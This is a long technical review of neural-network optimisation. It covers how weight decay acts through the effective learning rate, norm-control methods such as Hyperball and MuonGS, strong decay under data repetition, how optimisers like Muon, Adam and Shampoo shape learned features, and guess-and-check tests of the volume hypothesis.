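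Weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness in every architecture tested, and in convolutional networks it also damped the oscillations. In a fully connected network with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the sharpness levelled off at about 80, although the penalty's own curvature should have lowered the stability threshold only from 100 to 99.98. The loss still rose on some steps, so training remained at the edge of stability even though the sharpness was well below the usual threshold.

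Saether and colleagues also found that stronger decay lowered the Jacobian's largest squared singular value, another measure of its size. Full-batch training has no mini-batch noise, so a smaller Jacobian after training with decay is not enough to show that noise caused it.

Strong decay can also make training less stable. If the loss does not depend on the scale of some weights, halving those weights quadruples the curvature along them, which can push the sharpness past 2/η. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, found that stronger decay caused more sudden jumps in the training loss in a transformer with 187 million weights, in a ResNet-50 and in small networks with normalisation layers. The jumps did not occur in the same small networks without normalisation. Whether decay stabilises training therefore depends on its strength and on the architecture.

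### Is weight decay ever useful as an explicit regulariser?

D'Angelo and colleagues write in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in their conclusion they replace "never" with "seldom". For language models, they credit weight decay with better optimisation and numerical stability.

The weaker version fits the evidence from image classification. Networks with the same penalised loss had different test errors, and early weight decay still helped after it was turned off. These results show only that the penalised loss is not a sufficient explanation. The conjectured objective still contains (λ/2)‖w‖², and none of the experiments removes that term while keeping the noise at the same strength.

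"Never" is too strong for other problems. In a matrix-recovery experiment, *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) compared no decay, constant decay, and decay that stopped after 2,500 steps. All the runs fitted the measurements, but only the one whose decay stopped recovered the true matrix to within an error of 0.01. Decay steered training towards the right kind of solution, and stopping it allowed a more exact fit. In the theorem of Boursier and colleagues on slow norm reduction, the penalty moves the weights to a different solution without any gradient noise.

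For image classifiers, the claim would be in doubt if decay improved test accuracy in full-batch training with a very small learning rate, given enough steps for the decay to act. Another test would be to train without decay while matching both the noise scale and the relative step sizes of a decayed run. If the decayed network still did better, the penalty itself would be the likely reason. Bjorck and colleagues' rescaling experiment comes closest to this test, but the match was only rough, so it does not rule out a small direct effect of the penalty.

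## Weight decay and fixed weight norms in networks with normalisation layers

When a normalisation layer follows a weight matrix W, the matrix is often scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying it by a positive constant does not change the network's output. An L2 penalty on such a matrix cannot favour a simpler function, because scaling W down reduces the penalty whatever function the network computes. For example, if the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² is 8, dividing W by 100 lowers it to 0.0008. The penalised loss has no minimum, because scaling W down further always lowers it. Yet developers used weight decay to train GPT-3, Chinchilla, Llama and other language models with normalisation layers, and D'Angelo and colleagues found that training a small language model without it raised the final training loss.

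### Turning the weights

Scale invariance means that L(cW) = L(W) for every c > 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to W gives

∇L(cW) = ∇L(W)/c

so doubling the weights halves the gradient. The gradient is also perpendicular to W, because moving along W only rescales it.

For example, the function w₁/‖w‖ has gradient (1, 0) at w = (0, 1) and (0.5, 0) at w = (0, 2). With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one gradient step turns (0, 1) by about 0.1 radians but (0, 2) by only about 0.025 radians, because the step is half as long and the vector is twice as long. Only the direction of w affects the output, so doubling the norm makes learning four times slower.

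For plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate is therefore η/‖W‖². Adam and Muon rescale their gradients, so the length of an update barely depends on the gradient's size, and their effective learning rate is η/‖W‖.

### Where the norm settles

Suppose the optimiser's update has length U and is perpendicular to W. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step with weight decay changes the squared norm to

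(1 − ηλ)²‖W‖² + η²U²

Without decay, the norm can only grow. With decay, it settles where growth and shrinkage are equal. For small ηλ, this happens when 2ηλ‖W‖² = η²U², which gives

‖W‖ = U√(η/(2λ))

Each step then turns the weights by about

ηU/‖W‖ = √(2ηλ)

The norm depends on the ratio of η to λ, while the turning rate depends on their product.

Momentum complicates the calculation, because each update resembles the ones before it. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, work out the correction. For AdamW, the turning rate becomes

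√[2ηλ(1 − β₁) / (1 + (1 − ηλ)β₁)]

The table applies their formulas with β₁ = 0.9. The typical weight is the root mean square of the matrix's entries.

| η | λ | ηλ | Turn per step (radians) | Typical weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 0.0065 | 0.07 |
| 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0065 | 0.14 |
| 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.0008 | 0.0092 | 0.10 |

Wen and colleagues trained language models with the settings in the top two rows. The training loss curves were nearly the same, although the query and key matrices they inspected had about twice the norm in the run with η = 0.004. A penalty on weight norm would therefore be much larger for that run.

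The derivation assumes that the gradients are pure noise and that training has run for a long time. Real gradients also contain a signal, so the formulas are only approximate. But a training run of a model with 1.2 billion weights followed the predicted pattern. The norms of the query, key and value matrices rose during learning-rate warmup and shrank as the learning rate decayed, and the gradients grew as the norms shrank.

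The balance also takes time to establish. At ηλ = 0.0004, the influence of the starting value on the squared norm falls by a factor of e about every 1,250 steps. Until that influence has faded, weight vectors in runs with the same ηλ can turn at different speeds. If two such runs start from the same norm and one has twice the learning rate, its weight vector initially turns twice as fast.

### Replacing decay with a learning-rate schedule

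If weight decay works by controlling the turning rate, a suitable learning-rate schedule should be able to replace it. D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights. They recorded η/‖w‖ during runs with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, then trained without decay, adjusting η throughout to match the recorded ratio. At float32 precision, this reproduced the full loss curves of the runs with decay.

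In bfloat16, which stores 7 bits of a number's fraction compared with float32's 23, the runs without decay diverged halfway through training. D'Angelo and colleagues also trained on longer passages of text with an ordinary learning-rate schedule. With η = 0.001 and no decay, bfloat16 training diverged for all three random seeds, while float32 training was stable. Weight decay prevented the divergence, as did lowering η to 0.0006, but the lower η slowed training. Developers usually train large models in bfloat16, so weight decay has a practical benefit that the effective learning rate does not capture.

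Reduced overfitting cannot explain why weight decay lowered the training loss. It also cannot explain much of the improvement on new text, because these models saw almost every passage only once and had nearly the same loss on training and held-out text even without decay. An ordinary L2 penalty lowered the training loss about as much as decoupled decay did.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, ran a more demanding test. They trained the same model with learning rates that rose steadily, fell steadily or oscillated, and rescaled the weights at every step so that η/‖W‖ always followed the same course. For a model with 124 million weights, the loss differed from a reference run's by 0.0018 to 0.0026 on average, whereas changing only the random seed changed it by 0.011 to 0.016. In 26 such comparisons, with three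 optimisers and models of up to a billion weights, the average difference was always below 0.005.

This close match is surprising, because transformers are not exactly scale-invariant. A typical block takes a signal h and outputs h + F(norm(h)), so doubling the last matrix in F doubles the block's contribution relative to h.

Liu and colleagues also found that more scale invariance does not always improve the match. Removing the normalisation of queries and keys raised the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052. They then froze the gains, the trainable multipliers that a normalisation layer applies to each coordinate, which made the model more scale-invariant but raised the difference to 0.0184. The match was also worse when the learning rate and norm oscillated quickly. They suggest that the network compensates for changes in scale but needs time to do so, though they do not establish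 the mechanism.

### Why the benefit comes late

Runs with weight decay often have a higher loss than runs without it for much of training, but a lower loss at the end. Without decay, the weights keep growing, so the effective learning rate falls faster than η does. Decay keeps the effective learning rate higher for longer. The larger steps make faster progress, but they also add noise, which hides the progress until the learning rate falls.

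Liu and colleagues used this explanation to improve on weight decay. They made the weight norm follow that of a run with λ = 0.3 at first, then let it grow faster towards the end of training, which lowered the effective learning rate. The final loss was lower than with λ = 0.3 even though the weights were larger, so the benefit did not come from keeping the weights small.

### Controlling the norm directly

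Weight decay controls the norm only indirectly, through a balance that also depends on the learning rate. Loshchilov (2023), in *Weight Norm Control*, proposed choosing a target norm instead:

w ← w − k(1 − r‖w₀‖/‖w‖)w

Here w₀ is the vector of starting weights, r is the target norm divided by the starting norm, and k sets how quickly the norm approaches the target. Weight decay is the special case r = 0. With k = 1, the norm reaches its target in one step.

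Loshchilov trained GPT-2 with AdamW at λ = 0.1 and with a version of Adam that targeted a weight norm twice the initial one. Both runs ended with the same norm, but the validation loss was 2.902 with AdamW and 2.884 with the targeted version. In another experiment, AdamW needed about twice as many steps as the targeted version to reach 2.88. Loshchilov suggests that AdamW is less efficient because it grows the weights and then shrinks them. A simpler possibility is that the norms differed earlier in training, which would have given the two runs different effective learning rates.

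Wen and colleagues go further and fix the norm completely. Their method, Hyperball, works with any base optimiser. If R is the norm of a matrix at the start of training and u is the update that the base optimiser proposes, each step consists of two operations:

W′ = W − ηR · u/‖u‖

W ← R · W′/‖W′‖

The matrix moves a distance of ηR and then returns to norm R. If u is perpendicular to W, the step turns the matrix by about η radians, so the learning rate directly sets the turning rate. These matrices have no weight decay to tune.

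In Wen and colleagues' tests on models with 1.2 billion weights, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more training text to match MuonH, the combination of Muon and Hyperball. Their measure compares every method with AdamW, although they sometimes describe this result as a gain over Muon with weight decay. Muon with weight decay had an advantage of about 10% over AdamW, which leaves roughly 9–18% for Hyperball itself. At 8 billion weights, where they chose the settings by hand, MuonH's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's.

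On a public benchmark with a smaller model, Hyperball reduced Adam's step count from 5,625 to 4,875. It made almost no difference for Muon. After 3,325 steps, the validation loss was 3.2782 with Hyperball and 3.2790 with weight decay.

Hyperball also makes it easier to reuse a learning rate at a different model size. Across models with 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, about 3 with AdamW and about 4 with Muon and weight decay. Wen and colleagues tried learning rates spaced by a factor of 1.4, so the best one for Hyperball moved by only one step on their grid.

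### Letting the norm grow slowly

Glentis, Li and Hong (2026), in *MuonGS*, question whether the norm has to stay fixed. They add up the effective learning rate over training,

C = Σ η/‖W‖

and show that C limits how far the weights can move relative to their own size. If C has almost stopped growing, the weights can no longer change much.

In ordinary Muon, the update can point partly along W. If it keeps pointing away from zero, the norm grows in proportion to the number of steps. MuonGS removes this part before each step:

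u ← u − (⟨W, u⟩/‖W‖²) W

where ⟨W, u⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The remaining update is perpendicular to W, so it adds only η²‖u‖² to the squared norm, which therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. The norm itself grows no faster than the square root of that number.

The table shows the worst case after 100,000 steps, for a starting norm of 1 and updates that each move the weights by 0.01. The last column adds up the size of each step relative to the weight norm.

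| Method | Final norm | Total relative movement |
|---|---|---|
| Muon without norm control | 1,001 | 7 |
| MuonGS | 3.3 | 463 |
| Fixed norm | 1 | 1,000 |

Real training is less extreme, but Glentis and colleagues saw the same problem in a model with 160 million weights. Without norm control, raising Muon's learning rate 16-fold increased C only from 0.165 to 0.190, because larger steps also make the norm grow faster. With well-tuned weight decay, C reached 0.3 to 0.4, and perplexity was about 22.0 instead of 22.5.

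Glentis and colleagues found that MuonGS had lower perplexity than MuonH in long training runs, and they estimated that MuonH would have needed up to 15% more text to match it. They also found an advantage for MuonGS in a model with a billion weights, of which about 135 million were active for each token. They tuned the peak learning rate for each method, but in the main experiments η fell along the same schedule for both. The slowly growing norm in MuonGS makes the effective learning rate fall faster, so the gain may come from a better schedule. Glentis and colleagues also note that a large C makes continued learning possible but does not guarantee it, and they leave open which rate of norm growth is best.

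### Objections to Hyperball

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, argue that Hyperball's advantage comes mainly from the learning-rate schedule it imposes. They recorded how quickly MuonH rotated each weight matrix, then trained with ordinary Muon and weight decay, setting the learning rate at every step to match those rates of rotation. This largely reproduced MuonH's loss curve. They could also make MuonH behave like Muon.

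Liu and colleagues found the same in their version of this test. After a brief initial difference, the two loss curves stayed within 0.0012 of each other on average.

Xiao and colleagues also considered whether Hyperball helps by cancelling the part of the update that points along W. They found that this part had little direct effect on how far a single step turned the weights. This finding is not evidence against MuonGS, which removes the same part to slow the growth of the weight norm over many steps.

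For exactly scale-invariant networks, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, prove that Hyperball and its base optimiser can follow the same path. A step with weight decay leads to

(1 − ηλ)W − ηu

Dividing this by 1 − ηλ does not change its direction, so Hyperball turns the matrix in the same way if its learning rate is

η‖u‖ / ((1 − ηλ)‖W‖)

The gradients in the momentum average need rescaling too, because their size depends on the norm.

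Yuan and colleagues also identify a problem with earlier comparisons, which is that the same learning rate schedule can lower the effective learning rate by different amounts in Muon and MuonH. When they lowered the learning rate to 0.1 of its peak by the end of training, MuonH's effective learning rate also fell to 0.1 of its peak, but Muon's fell to about 0.047. Both methods reached a loss of 3.238 with this schedule. When MuonH's learning rate also fell to 0.047 of its peak, its loss improved to 3.221.

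They then transferred this result to Muon, which also reached 3.221. Their model was not exactly scale-invariant, so they computed Muon's gradients at weights rescaled to Hyperball's norm. With the same gradients and the same turning rate, Muon had to follow Hyperball's path, so its matching result is limited evidence that the schedule is enough. The experiments by Xiao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues are better tests of this because they changed only the learning rate.

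Hyperball still removes a setting that developers would otherwise have to tune, and its best learning rate varies less with model size. But the choice of learning-rate schedule matters. Xiao and colleagues found that lowering MuonH's learning rate more aggressively made it faster early on but worse than ordinary Muon later.

### Equal loss and learned features

In an exactly scale-invariant network, two runs whose weights have the same directions throughout training also have the same features and loss. Their weight matrices have the same rank, because multiplying a matrix by a positive number multiplies all its singular values equally. Weight decay may lower this rank, but a run without decay could reach the same rank with the right learning-rate schedule and rescaled gradients.

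Transformers are only approximately scale-invariant, and the evidence for them concerns loss. Liu and colleagues warn that runs with matching loss curves need not have the same weights, internal representations or performance on other tasks. For example, networks that learn modular addition can all answer correctly while using different numbers of frequencies. The matched runs used the same starting weights and data order, which may make their features more alike, but comparing losses cannot confirm this.

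Weight decay may still influence which features a network learns, even if it acts only through the effective learning rate. D'Angelo and colleagues found with image classifiers that the learning rate can change which solution a network reaches even at a fixed weight norm. Showing that a learning-rate schedule can replace weight decay therefore identifies how decay acts, but not which features it favours.

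### Embeddings, gains and output weights

Scale does matter for some parameters in a normalised network, such as the output matrix and the normalisation layers' gains. If one token's score is 2 higher than that of the only alternative, the model gives it a probability of 0.88. Doubling the output matrix increases the gap to 4 and the probability to 0.98. Doubling a gain doubles the signal that reaches the next matrix.

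Wen and colleagues therefore apply Hyperball only to the matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers. They use Adam for the gains and for the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input. Glentis and colleagues use AdamW for embeddings, gains and the output matrix. Loshchilov at first controlled the norm of the normalisation layers' parameters too, but got better results by leaving it uncontrolled.

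Fixing the norm of a matrix need not limit what the network can compute, because trainable gains can make up the difference in scale. If a matrix W follows a normalisation layer with gains γ, replacing W with cW and γ with γ/c leaves the output unchanged.

Where scale matters, weight decay can also work against minimising the training loss. Chen and colleagues propose cautious weight decay, which shrinks a weight only when the optimiser's update also moves it towards zero. In the toy model whose zero-loss solutions satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 2, this rule moves the weights from (3, −1) to (2, 0) and then stops, because any further move along the line would make one of them larger. With an L2 penalty, the weights would continue to (1, 1).

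Cautious decay generally lowered the final loss of language models with 338 million to 2 billion weights. Chen and colleagues attribute this to optimising the original loss, without the constraint on weight size that ordinary decay adds. The improvement held over a range of decay strengths, so weaker decay alone does not explain it. But cautious decay also changes how the weight norm develops during training, which could account for some of the gain by improving the effective learning rate.

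### Much stronger decay when data repeat

The case for seeing weight decay as a way to control step size is strongest when a model sees each passage once. When data is limited, developers may train on the same text many times, and overfitting becomes a problem. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* by restricting models to 200 million tokens of web text.

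At the usual weight decay of λ = 0.1, the loss on held-out text eventually rose with more passes through the data. Larger models did not solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together.

| Weights | Best λ | Best η | Passes | ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.0024 |
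| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.0048 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.0032 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.0032 |

The best weight decay for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models got larger.

Later work supports the link between stronger weight decay and data repetition. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares weight decay of λ = 0.1 with λ = 1.0. The stronger decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget in single-pass training, but a lower loss when data were limited and compute was plentiful. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports that more repetition calls for stronger decay, up to 1.6 for a model with 30 million weights.

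The effect of model size is less clear. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* finds that small models most need strong decay, whereas Kim and colleagues found that larger models needed stronger decay. They trained every model on the same amount of text, so the larger models had less data per weight.

Strong decay could reduce overfitting in at least two ways. It limits the size of parameters whose scale matters, such as the output weights, and it makes scale-invariant matrices turn faster. By the AdamW formula, 30 times as much decay at the same learning rate makes these matrices turn about 5.5 times as fast once their norms have settled. The table is consistent with the speed of turning affecting overfitting, since the best λ varies fourfold between models but ηλ, which determines that speed, varies only twofold.

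Kim and colleagues' search cannot separate these explanations because it looked for settings that no change to a single hyperparameter would improve. A more direct test would be to raise η and lower λ by the same factor. This keeps the eventual turning rate of scale-invariant matrices the same but weakens the pull towards zero relative to each update.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that the scale-sensitive parameters matter. It reports better results from a recipe that uses the same embeddings for input and output, applies weight decay to them, and regroups the training text before each pass. The recipe combines these changes, so its overall gain does not show how much the decay contributed.

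The best amount of decay also depends on whether the trained models are used alone or together. Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of several models with 300 million weights, each trained from a different random seed, and found that the best settings for a single model were not the best for the average. With less decay and more passes over the data, each model overfitted more, but the predicted loss for the average of a very large number of models fell from 3.34 to 3.27. Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra overfitting may help the models learn different aspects of the data.

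## What changes when the optimiser is swapped or removed

Replacing or removing the optimiser, while keeping the architecture and training data the same, is a more drastic experiment than changing the learning rate or weight decay. Any difference in the results then comes from the training procedure, but that includes more than the update rule. If one network fits the training data more closely than another, it may generalise differently for that reason alone. Weight decay is also hard to match, because its effect per step depends on the learning rate. With the same weight-decay coefficient λ, decay shrinks the weights a hundred times faster per step at a learning rate of 0.1 than at 0.001.

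### Shampoo, Adam and forgetting

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should design optimisers for the kind of solution they reach as well as for speed. Their main example is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They used SGD, AdamW and Shampoo to train small networks with one hidden layer on three digit-recognition tasks in turn, each with the pixels rearranged differently. Shampoo takes into account how changing one weight affects the gradient of another.

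All three optimisers started from the same weights in each of ten runs. Training with Shampoo caused the least forgetting and produced a hidden representation with a lower effective rank. But the researchers tuned the settings separately for each optimiser and used test error to decide when to stop training on each task, so the training losses were not matched. They do not report the weight decay.

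Pascanu and colleagues attribute the result to overshooting. Suppose a model outputs w₁ + w₂, both weights start at 0, and the target output is 2. Either weight could correct the error alone by moving to 2. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 1, moves both to 2, so the output overshoots to 4. An optimiser that accounts for the interaction between the weights moves each to 1. They suggest that repeated overshooting spreads a representation over more directions than it needs, which leaves less room for later tasks.

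In a second experiment, networks trained on the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through each pair. By the end, the network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair, while the one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help, which is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that Adam took larger steps. But with only one pass per pair, the two networks may have reached different training losses.

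### Muon's features on damaged and unfamiliar data

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these comparisons in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, ResNet-18 (11 million weights) and the transformer ViT-S (22 million), and GPT-2 language models on web text. They tested the networks on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged images and on text with typing errors. To measure transfer, they trained a new output layer for the image classifiers on other tasks, such as recognising car models, and fine-tuned the language models on instructions.

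The table gives some of the results. The first four rows show accuracy in per cent, and the last two show perplexity, where lower is better.

| Network and test | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, damaged images | 28.49 | 31.85 | 32.17 |
| ViT-S, damaged images | 54.12 | 49.22 | 55.84 |
| ResNet-18, car models | 49.24 | 52.48 | 52.96 |
| ViT-S, car models | 44.75 | 40.37 | 46.43 |
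| GPT-2 (124 million weights), typing errors | 39.70 | – | 37.89 |
| GPT-2 (124 million weights), after fine-tuning | 16.25 | – | 15.12 |

Muon came first in every row, although its lead over SGD on ResNet-18 was small. On satellite images, all the optimisers were within 0.4 points of one another for each network.

Ruan and colleagues gave every optimiser the same training budget and tuned each one's learning rate, but they did not match the optimisers on training loss. Muon generally trains faster, so some of its lead may come from having learned the original task better. They set weight decay to 0.0001 in all the ResNet-18 runs and tuned it for each optimiser on ViT-S. They trained the language models without weight decay, so it cannot explain Muon's lead there. The Muon runs used a second optimiser for some parameters, including the embeddings and output layers.

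Ruan and colleagues do compare optimisers at equal training loss in a simplified model. Its classes fall into blocks, much as dog breeds do, and each input combines a signal of strength a for its block with a signal of strength b for its class. A linear classifier starts from zero and trains with very small steps and no momentum. The result depends on how strongly it separates the blocks relative to the classes within a block. With n classes per block, this ratio is

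Muon: √(1 + a²n/b²)

Adam: 1 + an/b

For a = b and n = 100, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. The wrong classes that are hardest to rule out lie in the same block as the right one, so at equal loss a smaller ratio gives a larger average margin. It also gives a higher effective rank. Gradient descent has a larger ratio than Muon until the loss becomes extremely small. With 100 blocks of 100 classes, Muon keeps its advantage at least until the loss reaches about 10⁻²⁹.

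In the trained networks, too, Muon's representations had a higher effective rank. Averaged over the layers of ViT-S, it was 6.88 for Muon, 3.39 for SGD and 1.86 for Adam. Ruan and colleagues regard a high effective rank as a sign of rich features that transfer well, whereas Pascanu and colleagues credit Shampoo's low effective rank with reducing forgetting. The disagreement is striking because the two optimisers are closely related. If Shampoo uses only the current gradient G, with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, its update is

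(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ

which is also Muon's update without momentum. Effective rank alone therefore cannot show which optimiser has learned better features. It may matter that one group tested forgetting in small networks and the other tested transfer in larger ones.

### Learning features in order or all at once

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for tasks on which Muon does worse because, unlike gradient descent, it does not learn strong components first. In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a component with singular value s, while a simplified Muon takes time proportional to √s. If the singular values are 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker component as the stronger one, while the simplified Muon takes half as long.

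They then used SGD and Muon to train small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, adding to each image a bright pixel whose position also indicated the digit. They tested which clue each network relied on by showing it images where the two disagreed, such as a 4 with the pixel for 3. The SGD network mostly followed the handwritten digit, and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. Both clues could still be read from the last hidden layer of either network, so the optimiser had changed which clue the output relied on without removing the other.

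SGD's preference is not always helpful. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger feature, and SGD did worse than Muon on digits without the pixel. The comparison is also limited because the researchers used a weight decay of 0.1 for Muon but do not report the value for SGD, and they tuned the learning rates without matching the training losses.

Their second task isolates the optimiser better. A linear network receives one of four numbers in any of seven input formats and must produce the matching vector through any of seven output layers. All the formats share a hidden layer of 64 × 64 weights. Training covers only 14 of the 49 input-output pairs. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted these pairs perfectly, but only SGD's network worked on the other 35. Its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the number of dimensions in the task, while the simplified Muon's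 had a much higher effective rank.

A component that serves many pairs receives gradients from all of them, so under SGD it grows faster than components that serve only one. The simplified Muon removes this advantage by making all the singular values of the update equal. Dragutinović and colleagues do not mention weight decay for this task, but both networks had fitted the training data, so unfinished training cannot explain the failure on new pairs.

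A similar difference appeared in a small transformer trained to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes. The network trained with SGD could count in steps of −2, which were not in its training data, and the one trained with Muon could not. The Muon run had no weight decay, and adding weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 did not help. But SGD also failed when the loss was changed to cross-entropy, or when layer normalisation or feed-forward layers were added. Language models normally have all three, so we can infer little about them from this result.

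### Muon in networks with built-in symmetry

Some architectures have built-in properties that a network would otherwise have to learn. An equivariant network, for example, guarantees that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. In *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, Stupariu and Manolache (2026) compared Adam and Muon on equivariant and related geometric networks. One task was to classify 3D shapes, given as sets of points, into 40 classes. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over four seeds.

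| Architecture | Adam, clean | Muon, clean | Adam, damaged | Muon, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN (equivariant to rotation) | 76.91 | 82.08 | 65.76 | 70.12 |
| PointNet | 84.53 | 87.21 | 72.85 | 75.87 |
| DGCNN | 87.10 | 89.06 | 75.26 | 77.84 |

Stupariu and Manolache searched over learning rate and weight decay for each optimiser, then reported the best checkpoint from each run. This is a fair test of which optimiser works better in practice. They did not hold weight decay or training loss fixed, so the gain may not come entirely from Muon's update rule.

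Muon's gains were also less consistent on molecules. It had a lower average error on nine of twelve chemical properties in one dataset, but often by less than the variation between seeds. It showed no clear gain on a peptide dataset and did worse on ZINC, another molecular dataset.

Muon's solutions for the 3D shapes had higher-rank weights and representations than Adam's. They were also sharper, with the largest curvature of the loss 4.75 times Adam's for EGNN and almost 22 times Adam's for PointNet. Low curvature therefore does not explain Muon's better accuracy, although curvature is an imperfect measure because rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function the network computes.

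### Guess and check

Guess and check tests the optimiser's role by removing it. It draws all the weights at random and redraws them until the network classifies every training example correctly. The accepted networks are a random sample of interpolating solutions, so any success on new inputs comes from the architecture, the data and the distribution of the random weights.

Suppose a linear classifier with two weights has only one training input, (1, 0), in the positive class. Half of all weight directions fit this input, and about 94% of those also put the nearby input (1, 0.2) in the positive class, even though no optimiser has selected them. The volume hypothesis is that something similar happens in neural networks, where the weight settings that fit the data and generalise well take up far more space than those that fit it but generalise poorly.

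Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained the same image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two other methods. All 13 versions generalised far better than a linear model. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tried guess and check and another gradient-free search method. They reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples.

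The method is limited to small datasets because the compute it needs grows exponentially with the number of examples. Random guessing between two classes has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting 16 examples all right, and about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance for 32. With ten classes and 30 examples, the chance is 1 in 10³⁰.

### The starting weights decide the comparison

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the test and reached a different conclusion. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, to distinguish handwritten 0s from 7s, with 16 training images and no weight decay. For each method, they collected 2,000 networks with no training errors.

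Guess and check reached an average test accuracy of 82.8%, and SGD reached 83.6% when each starting weight was a random number between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiments. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

With large starting weights, the gradients almost vanish once the network classifies every training image correctly, so SGD stops with a small margin. Guess and check avoids this because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network does not change the predicted class. SGD's advantage was only 0.8 points from large starting weights, so the 13.5-point advantage depends on the starting scale as well as on SGD.

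Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks made no training errors, but their cross-entropy was still above zero, so SGD could keep changing them. Test accuracy improved in almost every case.

None of these comparisons match networks by training loss, and researchers disagree about how to do so. Chiang and colleagues compared networks whose losses were similar after dividing the outputs by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. Peleg and Hein object that this product can greatly overstate how strongly a network responds to its input, especially in wide networks. For example, the 100 × 100 identity matrix leaves every input unchanged, but its Frobenius norm is 10. They instead divided the outputs by the largest response they measured on the data. At a fixed normalised loss, wider guess-and-check networks looked better under the first measure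 but worse under the second. Peleg and Hein therefore base their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein found that making networks wider improved SGD's accuracy but left that of guess and check about the same. Width also did not change the chance that a random network fitted the training data. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. More depth made guess and check worse, while SGD stayed level or also got worse, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. They tested a fully connected network, LeNet and a small ResNet with at most 32 training images, and they do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

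*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander et al., 2025) studies the same question mathematically, for matrix factorisation. It proves that guess and check gets worse as width increases, eventually doing no better than chance, and gets better as depth increases. It also reports small experiments on 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements.

A 2 × 2 matrix with three known entries, all equal to 1, helps explain why. If the matrix is a column times a row, it has rank 1 and the missing entry must be 1. If it is instead the product of a 2 × k and a k × 2 matrix with random entries, each of its entries is a sum of k random terms. As k grows, the four entries become independent, so the known entries no longer help predict the missing one. Multiplying many random matrices together has the opposite effect. One singular value usually comes to dominate the others, so the product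 is close to rank 1, which helps if the true matrix has low rank.

These results differ from Peleg and Hein's on both width and depth, but the two settings are not alike. A very wide ReLU network with random weights still tends to give similar outputs for similar images, so guess and check can do better than chance. A preference for low rank helps in matrix completion, but distinguishing photographs may need a more complex function. The effect of architecture therefore depends on whether the functions it makes likely suit the task.

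### More training data

According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), Yang and colleagues found support for the volume hypothesis on larger datasets. They used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how many weight settings reach each level of performance. In many of their tasks, the typical setting with a low training loss generalised at least as well as a network trained with carefully tuned SGD.

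Pakman and colleagues suspected that dataset size explained the disagreement, so they studied sizes in between. They trained networks on 30, 300 or 600 images to classify digits or clothing into ten classes. Every weight was either 1 or −1. The basic network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one had 76,282 and a wider one had 151,862.

The basic network has about 10²²⁸⁶⁶ possible weight settings, far too many to sample until one fits. Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q:

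1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which makes a return to that pair less likely.
4. Once the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue.

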